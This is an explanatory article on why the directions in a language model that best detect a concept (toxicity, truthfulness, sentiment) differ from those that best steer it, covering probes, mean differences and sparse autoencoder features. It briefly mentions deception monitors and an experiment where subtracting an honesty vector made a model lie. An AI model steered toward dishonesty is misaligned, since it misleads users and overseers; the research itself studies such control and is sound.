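# How the parts of a language model that detect a concept differ from the parts that produce it

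## Reading and writing a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Researchers have found that the intermediate numbers carry information about recognisable concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. They read this information to learn whether a concept is present in the text the model is processing. They also write it, by altering the numbers while the model runs so that the output changes.

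AI safety researchers want to read concepts from a model's internal state and write concepts into it. A monitor that reads deception could catch a lie that looks innocent in the text, and an intervention that writes honesty could prevent one. Much of the work on either is based on the assumption that the part of the model that best detects a concept is also the part to change. Experiments since 2023 have cast doubt on this assumption. Toxicity, meaning insulting, obscene or abusive language, is a convenient example because researchers have both read it and written it in many models.

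### The residual stream and the directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector accumulates every layer's contribution. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its value at a given layer a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, a small and much-studied model, the vector holds 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers.

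A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. To score a hidden state h along a direction w, we multiply their matching entries and add up the products, written w·h. The same operation on two directions gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In so many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 indicates a real but loose relation.

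One way to find a direction for toxicity is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on GPT-2 medium using a set of 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens in each comment and trained the classifier to find the direction that best separated the two groups. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

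The other recipe, the mean difference, needs no training. It subtracts the average hidden state of clean texts from the average hidden state of toxic ones. *ConVAWG* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic abusive dialogue for research, computes its toxicity vector this way from pairs of toxic and clean comments, then scales the vector to length one. The two recipes can give quite different directions from the same texts because a probe, unlike the mean difference, can account for how widely the texts within a class scatter.

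Accuracy is an awkward measure of a detector because it depends on the threshold for calling a text toxic. Like much of the field, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, instead use AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means guessing.

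Writing is arithmetic of the same kind. In steering, one adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. In ablation, one removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Ablation sets the score along v to exactly zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. It removes only the component along v that a hidden state already has, whereas steering adds the same vector to every hidden state.

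Lee, Bai and colleagues steered GPT-2 with their own probe. They subtracted its direction at the last layer while the model completed 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text, and the average toxicity score of the completions fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.56. Steering strong enough to change one thing usually disturbs others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call this disturbance the side effect and measure it as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They compare two steering directions only at an equal side effect, so that neither looks better just because the experimenter pushed harder.

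### Why people expected one direction to do both jobs

The expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. It owes much of its appeal to an old observation about word vectors: subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if there were a single direction for gender. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the general form. A hidden state x is a weighted sum of feature vectors,

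x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a direction that stands for one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the present text. Most of the strengths are zero at any moment, and the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

Suppose v₁ is the vector for toxicity. Scoring x along v₁ returns approximately a₁, since the other terms contribute almost nothing. Adding c·v₁ to x gives exactly the hidden state the model would have had if the text had been more toxic by the amount c. So the same vector can be used both to measure toxicity and to change it. This reasoning assumes that toxicity has a single vector and that the later layers use that vector to predict the next word.

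It is unsettled how much of this holds in real models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, while the weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. The survey also covers the best-known attempt to prove that reading and writing a concept are linked, by Park and colleagues in 2024. They showed that the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept and the claim that adding a vector can change it are unified if angles in the space are redefined by a suitable rule, the causal inner product. Their proof covers only the last layer, where just the unembedding remains to be computed, whereas most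 probing and steering takes place in the middle layers.

Researchers still built on the assumption, and the early results encouraged them. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) extracted "reading vectors" for a range of concepts. On held-out examples, their honesty vector distinguished with over 90% accuracy between cases in which they had instructed a model to be honest and cases in which they had instructed it to be dishonest. Adding the same vector to the model's hidden states made it give honest statements even when instructed to lie, and subtracting the vector made an honest model lie.

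For toxicity, the purest example of the assumption is *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024). The researchers treated each neuron (a single unit within a layer) as a toxicity detector and measured its AUROC on 500 toxic and 2,000 clean sentences. They then scaled down the output of every neuron that did better than chance, with larger reductions for better detectors, so that a perfect detector would output zero. In the model Mistral-7B, toxicity dropped by a factor of 2.2 and perplexity rose by 0.72. In another model, MPT-7B, dampening randomly chosen neurons left toxicity almost unchanged, so the good detectors did contribute to producing toxic text. But when the researchers set the detectors' outputs to zero in the same model, toxicity began to rise again once they had zeroed more than about 2,000.

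*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) continues this practice by extracting concept vectors from classifiers and using them both to detect concepts, including toxicity, and to steer the model. Other methods make steering depend on detection. *GAPS* (2026) describes steering that acts against toxic output only when the context so far contains toxic content. Conditional steering of this kind can use different directions for detection and steering, but what it detects must correlate with what it changes.

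Toxicity may be an unusually favourable case for the assumption. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probe experiment in four models. Every probe exceeded 91% accuracy, and subtracting its direction lowered toxicity in all four models, from 0.507 to 0.350 in Mistral-7B. But these probes, like the GPT-2 probe, were at the last layer, where a direction affects the token scores almost directly. The tokens the probe vectors promoted were mostly obscenities, and a vector that recognises swearing has little room there to differ from one that makes swear words likelier. A change made in a middle layer must still pass through many further computations. Neither experiment compared the probe with the mean difference, so the results show that the probe direction can be used to change toxicity but leave open whether a better direction exists.

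Zou and colleagues used several methods to derive directions for utility, meaning how desirable a described situation is. They tested how accurately each direction detected utility and how much manipulating it changed what the model wrote. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gave the most accurate direction, but strengthening or suppressing that direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

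### The predict/control discrepancy

Wattenberg and Viégas called this pattern a predict/control discrepancy. They pointed to four reports, including Zou and colleagues', in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it. In another of the four, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that steering along the mean difference improved truthfulness more than steering along the direction of a trained probe.

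One explanation is that a probe will use anything that correlates with toxicity in its training texts, including things that play no part in producing toxic words. Wattenberg and Viégas accept this and add a less obvious mechanism, which would operate even if the probe detected only toxicity.

It starts from a weakness of sums. If a model represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", it cannot record which animal is sitting on which. One remedy is to pass one of the two vectors through a matrix before adding, so that its contribution arrives in a recognisably different form. Attention, the part of a transformer layer that carries information from one token to another, does something similar. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer whose only function is to add information about the previous token to the current one:

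t′ = t + A·t_prev

Here t is the hidden state of the current token before the layer, t_prev is that of the previous token, and A is a matrix that rotates vectors far from their original directions. Let v be the direction for toxicity before the layer. After the layer, toxicity has two directions: v represents the toxicity of the current word, and Av represents that of the previous word. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The two directions are likely to be nearly perpendicular, so an analyst who did not know about A could mistake them for unrelated concepts.

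Whether a probe learns v, Av or a mix of the two depends on an incidental choice of which token positions to train it on. If the researcher uses hidden states from many positions, they will contain both directions and the probe will learn something like v + Av. If she uses only the last token of each prompt, and that token is usually a harmless word like "of", the score along v will be uninformative and the probe will learn Av alone. Either probe may detect toxicity very well.

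Now she wants the model to write less toxic text. The later layers may well weight the two scores differently when they choose the next word, and the current word's toxicity plausibly counts for more than the previous word's. If so, the best intervention subtracts c₁v + c₂Av with c₁ and c₂ unequal, and she can't learn the right ratio from either probe.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the toxicity of the next word equals three times the score along v plus the score along Av, and every push must have length one. Subtracting Av, the direction of the last-token probe, lowers toxicity by 1. Subtracting v + Av, the direction of the many-token probe, lowers it by about 2.8 after rescaling to length one. The best push gives v three times the weight of Av and lowers toxicity by about 3.2. This push has a cosine of 0.89 with the many-token probe but only 0.32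 with the last-token probe, even though the last-token probe could detect toxicity perfectly on the tokens it was trained on.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe this analysis as speculative. Real attention layers also contain nonlinear steps, and their matrices may not rotate vectors far from their starting point. They suggest looking for echoes by checking whether a single matrix maps many of a model's features onto apparent duplicates, which would strongly support the idea. The example does show that a discrepancy can arise in a perfectly linear model with a perfectly good probe, so finding one is not evidence that the probe was badly made.

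Which kind of vector detects better and which steers better can also depend on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio, who call the discrepancy between detecting and steering a read/write dissociation, compared logistic regression probes with mean-difference vectors in one model. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and the mean difference steered better. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, the reverse was true.

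### Three claims that the literature runs together

A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering the model. This can happen in at least three different ways, and it matters which one applies. Lee, Canby and colleagues criticize a related confusion between showing that a representation contains a concept and showing that the model uses it. A probe can support only the first claim. But even when the model does use the representation, steering with the probe's direction may work poorly.

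A model can represent toxicity at a layer where both reading and writing work, but the vector that reads it best points in a different direction from the vector that writes it best. The echo example is one such case. This is easy to fix by computing a second vector, often from the same texts, and steering with that one.

Some features or layers respond when toxic language appears in the input, and others make toxic language more likely in the text that follows. The architecture allows this separation even within a single neuron. In the layers that Lee, Bai and colleagues studied, each neuron compares its key vector with the residual stream to set its activity, then adds a separate value vector to the stream in proportion to that activity. After they trained GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic continuations, the value vectors that promote toxic words were virtually unchanged, with cosine similarities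 above 0.99 to the originals. The neurons had instead become less active, because the residual stream had moved away from the regions to which their key vectors respond.

Yang and colleagues found that the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxicity probe accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect of this kind of training. Bajwa and Poesio report that the best layer for steering a behaviour can come well before the best layer for detecting it. In such cases, a better vector at the place where the behaviour is detected may not help much, and one has to look elsewhere for the part that produces it.

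**A model can detect a property without producing the behaviour one would expect to follow.** A chat model might detect that a message is abusive and still reply abusively, or detect that a request is harmful and still comply. Harm and refusal are separate concepts here, so the existence of a "refusal direction" that controls whether a model declines does not settle how the model detects harm. Li and colleagues measured a gap of this general sort for truthfulness. In one model, a probe's accuracy at classifying answers as true or false exceeded the model's accuracy at giving true answers by 40 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the way accuracy was measured, since the probe would score 50% by guessing, but the model clearly contained information that it did not use in its answers. Where this third claim is true, even a perfect vector for harm could raise the model's internal estimate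 of harm by any amount without producing a refusal, because the two are not connected.

The three claims are easy to confuse because the usual first experiment, training a probe and then steering with it, gives the same disappointing result in each case. Telling them apart requires comparing two vectors at one layer, different components, or inputs where the property occurs without the behaviour or the behaviour without the property. In the cases that follow, truthfulness and sentiment bear mainly on the first claim, sparse features on the second, and harmful requests and unanswerable questions on the third.

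## Truthfulness and sentiment: the best probe is not the best steering direction

Li and colleagues found that steering along the mean difference improved truthfulness more than steering along a trained probe, but they were comparing two fixed vectors, and a third direction could have been better than both. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions from a probe to the mean difference, for truthfulness and for sentiment, in three models. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not among those that steered it best. Part of the reason is statistical, and researchers who study brain recordings had worked it out long before anyone steered a language model.

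### How a detector cancels noise

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that has to find a brain signal using two recording channels. The first channel picks up the signal together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels equally large weights even though the second contains no signal. In another of the paper's examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

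Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the weights that extract the signal, here (1, −1). The pattern is how strongly the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0). A decoder can put weight on a source only to cancel noise, so brain researchers still convert filters into patterns before interpreting them, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

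The same thing can happen in a hidden state. Take a model with only two neurons, A and B, and suppose that true and false statements differ on average by

Δμ = (1, 0)

so that truth raises A by 1 and leaves B alone. Within each class, both neurons have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. They mostly rise and fall together, for reasons that have nothing to do with truth.

Scoring a state along Δμ uses only A, and the class averages on that score are one standard deviation apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d = 1, so the AUROC is 0.76.

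Neuron B is useless on its own, since its average is the same for true and false statements. But it shows how much of A's value is noise that the two neurons share. Subtracting 0.8 times B from A leaves the class averages 1 apart and shrinks the variance to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The standard deviation is now 0.6, so d rises to 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88. No other way of scoring these states ranks them better. The general formula for this detector, known as the Fisher discriminant, is

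w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. In the example w is proportional to (1, −0.8), which lies about 39 degrees from Δμ.

When used for steering, adding Δμ to the states of false statements moves them exactly onto the states of true ones. Adding (1, −0.8) raises A by the same amount but also lowers B by 0.8, although truth makes no difference to B. Since the two neurons normally move together, this produces an unusual combination of values, and the shifted states end up centered about 1.3 standard deviations from the average true statement, allowing for the correlation. Subtracting 0.8 times B makes a probe's score less noisy, but steering adds the vector to the state itself, so the −0.8 becomes an extra change to the state.

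Haufe and colleagues' conversion recovers the displacement by multiplying the probe by the covariance of all the states, true and false together. With equal numbers of true and false statements, this turns (1, −0.8) into (0.61, 0), which points along Δμ.

Whether Δμ steers better than the probe depends on what the later layers do with A and B. If they use only A, a push of length one along Δμ changes the result by 1, and a push of length one along the probe changes it by 0.78. But the later layers might cancel the noise by computing A − 0.8B, as the probe does. Then the push along Δμ still changes the result by 1, while the push along the probe changes it by 1.28. A network trained to predict text could well have learned to cancel noise, so it takes an experiment to find out which direction steers better.

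### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Sadeghi and Becker compute their series of directions from a single formula,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

in which I is the identity matrix and the number λ determines how far the direction departs from the Fisher discriminant. At λ = 0 the formula gives the discriminant. As λ grows, the correlations in Σ matter less and less, and the direction approaches Δμ. In the two-neuron example it is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), so at λ = 1 the angle to Δμ has shrunk from 39 degrees to 22, and at λ = 10 to 4.

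A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker estimate Σ from fewer texts than that, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and the low end of the series is no longer a true Fisher discriminant. Adding λI makes the matrix invertible. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in one model and several thousand in another.

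The researchers probed and steered LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with 5,882 reference answers marked true or false. For sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions from about half of each dataset and ran every test on the rest.

They measured steering by how much it shifted the model's probabilities. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. These probabilities can shift without changing which answer the model gives.

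They compared all the directions at an equal side effect, measured as the disturbance on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They set the level to what the mean difference caused at one modest strength.

### Where detection peaks and where steering peaks

Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at much larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. In Gemma, the extreme case, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance, yet steering along it moved the answers toward the truth about as much as in Qwen and more than in LLaMA.

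For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction in the series did clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. A direction chosen using half of the test reviews had 27–56% more effect on the other half than the mean difference did.

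This gain for sentiment was fragile. In the main experiment, the probe's texts contained up to 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompt contained 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment using the same texts for probing and steering. They made a similar change for truthfulness, where the steering prompt had included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

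| Concept | Model | λ = τ, different texts | λ = τ, same texts | Chosen direction, different texts | Chosen direction, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
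| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the same texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. Directions near the probe steer weakly, and the advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, that advantage grows, but mainly because removing the instruction cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds. Even so, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that detected best.

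That ordering is the result that held through every change to the experiment. The experiment covered ten depths in each model, which gives 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A direction counted as "best" if the data could not distinguish it from the top one, to within one standard error. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference than the best probes, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness. The ordering also held when steering rotated the hidden state toward a direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four combinations where rotation was strong enough to use up the budget. Varying the budget from a quarter to four times its original size did not move the best steering direction back to λ = τ either.

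Whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference depends on the layer, the texts and the steering method. For truthfulness, it did so at several later layers, where steering along the mean difference had become weak but truth was still easy to detect. In LLaMA, the effect of the mean difference on truthfulness fell from 0.333 at layer 14 to 0.011 at layer 28, even though the side-effect budget was larger at layer 28. The best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94 between those layers.

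The two-neuron example left open what the later layers respond to. Sadeghi and Becker answer this indirectly with a simple model in which only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behavior. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine with Δμ and how hard the budget allows one to push. Near the probe, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as for Δμ, too little to make up for the poor alignment. The simple model correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment, so something perpendicular to Δμ does contribute there. It also underestimated the effects in Gemma, whose Δμ has a large component that neither detects nor steers.

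The mean difference is thus a reasonable displacement, but it includes everything that differed on average between the two sets of texts, including differences unrelated to the concept. A direction between the mean difference and the probe can remove some of these unrelated differences, which may be why such directions sometimes steer better.

These findings concern probes computed from a formula. Logistic regression approaches the same direction if the classes follow normal distributions with a shared covariance and there is plenty of data, but training a probe on a few thousand examples can produce a different direction. For a third concept, "unknown", the difference between the best directions for detecting and steering was less clear.

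### Carrying a probe and a steering vector into another model

Two language models have different hidden spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one means nothing in the other until someone translates it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts that both models had processed:

h_target ≈ M·h_source + b

A steering vector is a displacement, so the map M applies to it directly, and a shift of δ in the source model becomes a shift of Mδ in the target model. To score a target state with the source model's probe w, we first convert the state back into the source space with a reverse map N, then apply w. This is equivalent to scoring the target state with Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. If the map between the models were a pure rotation, M and Nᵀ would transform a vector in the same way. They differ because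 the fitted maps stretch some directions more than others.

When Gemma's mean difference was carried into the other two models as a displacement, it had 62–81% of the effect of their own mean differences. When it was carried as a probe, it had between −13% and 7%. Probes carried into Gemma as probes kept 86–91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, while those carried as displacements kept at most 17%. This is probably the most direct evidence that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, since the same list of numbers works or fails depending on which kind it is treated as.

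When each direction was transferred between models by its proper route, probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance above chance across the twelve combinations of model pair and concept. Mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. This gap may not mean that models agree more on how to detect a concept than on how to produce it.

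The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the count. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe close to the maximum can lose much of its separation while its AUROC barely changes. When separation is measured as the distance between the classes in standard deviations, carried probes kept 65–79% of it, and the count fell to 9 of 12. The maps also fit the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral ones, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The twelve cases are far from independent, because there are only three models and each appears in two thirds of the pairs. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

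### Attempts to compute a steering vector from a probe

If a probe and a displacement differ in a systematic way, it may be possible to compute one from the other. Haufe and colleagues' conversion does this with the covariance of the hidden states. Two other proposals start from the final step of a language model, where the relation between the hidden state and the output is known exactly. The probability of the next token y is

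P(y) ∝ exp(h·u_y)

where h is the last hidden state and u_y is the vector for token y in the unembedding.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, test whether pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", have unembedding vectors that all differ in the same direction, r. If they do, r detects the concept, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to r·h, where h is the hidden state. Using r avoids a problem with trained probes, which can pick up accidental correlations in their training data, such as French texts being mostly about men.

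A steering displacement s should make the next word more likely to be female and change nothing else. It must therefore raise the score along r, the detector for "female", without changing the score for any other concept that can vary independently, such as language or capitalization. This means s must be perpendicular to the detectors for those other concepts, but it need not be parallel to r. Suppose the detector for "female" is (1, 0) and the detector for "French" is (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the score for "female" by 1 but also raises the score for "French" by 0.8. Adding (0.6, −0.8), which has the same length, raises the score for "female" by 0.6 and leaves the score for "French" unchanged.

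Nobody can list the detectors of every concept, so Park, Choe and Veitch derive a shortcut:

s = C⁻¹r

Here C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The causal inner product uses C⁻¹ to measure angles, which makes the detector and the displacement for a concept coincide. The derivation assumes that there are enough independent concepts to span the whole space, and that independent concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even under these assumptions, one scale factor per dimension remains undetermined, and the paper sets them all to 1 because it has no principle for choosing them.

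They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, and the word pairs lined up for all but one. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female displacement made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but it did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". They also report that, under their rule, the directions of independent concepts are nearly perpendicular, as the theory requires. This is weaker support than it seems, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and its follow-up, reports that such perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

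The causal inner product does reveal a problem with ordinary angles. Multiplying all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the last hidden states by the transpose of its inverse, doesn't change any prediction. Training therefore doesn't determine the angle between a detector and a displacement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more general point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same. So a low cosine between a probe and a steering vector means little on its own. Comparing their effects on the output, as Sadeghi and Becker do, avoids this problem.

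All three researchers who introduced the causal inner product also worked on *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes the earlier approach for considering only the odds between paired words. Steering can produce the right odds of "queen" against "king" while also shifting probability to unrelated words. If a model is continuing "He is my" and we steer it from male to female, probability should move from "father" to "mother", and "friend" should stay as likely as before.

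They call the usual practice of adding a probe vector to a hidden state a "type mismatch", and propose dual steering instead. It describes a state by the average unembedding vector of the tokens the model predicts there, and adds the probe vector β to that average. For a small step ε, this amounts to finding the change Δh in the hidden state that satisfies

C_h·Δh = εβ

where C_h is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The matrix has the same function as C in the causal inner product, but it depends on the context and changes as steering proceeds, so one has to recompute it at every step.

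Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, of all the hidden states with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution differs least from the original. If the concept is also independent of everything else about the next word, dual steering changes those other properties as little as possible. The proof requires a probe that gives the correct probability of the concept at every possible hidden state, including states unlike any in its training data, which they admit is a stringent requirement. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, C_h reflects only a few tokens and the equation may have no solution, so they add a small multiple of the identity matrix, much as Sadeghi and Becker do with λ.

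In Gemma-3-4B and in a model that matches images with captions, dual steering changed the intended concept with less disturbance than simple addition. For example, when the goal was to steer verbs toward the third person, dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while simple addition gave considerable probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Simple addition did much better when the vector was the mean difference of hidden states, though it could still reorder the unrelated words. This fits the truthfulness results, because a mean difference of hidden states is already a displacement and needs no conversion.

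Both methods apply only to the last layer, and extending them to the middle layers remains future work. The same reasoning suggests what a conversion in the middle layers would need. Let g be the gradient of the behavior, meaning how much each number in the hidden state affects it, and let F be the matrix that gives the side effect of a small push. The push with the largest effect for a given side effect is then proportional to F⁻¹g. Both g and F depend on what the later layers compute, whereas the probe Σ⁻¹Δμ depends only on how hidden states are distributed over a set of texts. The probe and F⁻¹g therefore need not agree, and making the probe more accurate would not show whether they do.

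### A good steering vector made from probes

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that there are more options than detecting with a probe and steering with the mean difference. They studied conflicts between an instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets the rules, and one from the user. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, but its hidden state just before it answered indicated which instruction it would follow.

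They computed three directions for this outcome. The plain mean difference classified 81% of cases correctly, barely more than the 80% they got from the type of conflict and the wording style alone. Logistic regression reached 92%, and the Fisher discriminant reached 97%. (They call the discriminant a "mass-mean" direction, which is easy to confuse with the mean difference.) The discriminant and the mean difference were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.02 across layers.

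The steering test used four conflicts, such as whether to answer in JSON (a data format) or in plain text, and measured the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt. Without steering, the share was 0.132. The discriminant separated the outcomes best, but steering with it raised the share only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Sadeghi and Becker found the same failure near the probe end of their series, in a very different task.

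Steering worked with an average of probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe for each of the four conflicts and steered with the mean of the four vectors, which raised the rate to 0.530. At a slightly lower strength, the individual probes reached between 0.11 and 0.26, and their average reached 0.395. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together was also weaker than the average, although it pointed in a similar direction.

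The noise-cancelling account may explain this result, though they did not test it. Each probe contains corrections for the noise in its own kind of conflict, and these would partly cancel in the average, leaving more of what the four conflicts have in common. If so, averaging removes some of the corrections that make a probe good at detecting but poor at steering. They never steered with the plain mean difference, so we don't know whether it would have worked even better.

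The result comes from one model and four conflicts between instructions about format and style, and even there the average did not always work. Each conflict had two versions, which differed in which instruction was in the system prompt. Steering had almost no effect in two of the eight versions. For example, the model still did not write JSON when the system prompt asked for it and the user wanted plain text, although the same vector worked well when the two instructions were swapped.

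## Sparse features and layers: some respond to the input, others drive the output

Probes and mean differences both start from texts labeled for a concept. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of features from unlabeled text, and researchers then work out what each feature represents, usually from the words that activate it. To steer the model, they pick the feature that seems to match the concept they want. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this often selects the wrong feature, because a feature that responds to a word in the input rarely makes the model write that word.

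### How a sparse autoencoder reads and writes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to take apart and rebuild the hidden states of one layer. Its encoder converts a hidden state x into a much longer list of activations, one per feature:

a = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from this list:

x̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec

The function σ sets low values to zero, and training penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any token. Arad and colleagues used autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

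Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has one vector in the encoder and another in the decoder. The encoder vector scores hidden states, as a probe does. The decoder vector is added to the rebuilt state in proportion to the feature's activation, so researchers steer by raising that activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder vector as the better representation of a concept, for the same reason that Haufe and colleagues prefer patterns to filters. But the autoencoder learns only to rebuild the hidden states of its own layer, so its training does not ensure that later layers respond to a feature's decoder vector by producing whatever activates its encoder.

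The logit lens gives a quick guess at which tokens a feature promotes. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to the feature's decoder vector. This gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote if it reached the end of the model unchanged. For one feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five tokens are all forms of "hair".

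### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues treat a feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens as a description of its role. They then test whether these tokens match what activates the feature and what the feature makes the model write.

For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each at which it is most active. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the list:

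input score = (activating tokens on the list) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then find the token on the list that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary contains V tokens, then

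P = (1 − r/V)·p

output score = P with the push − P without it

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor (1 − r/V) is nearly 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, which makes the output score close to the rise in probability.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer, 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and very few features in any layer scored high on both.

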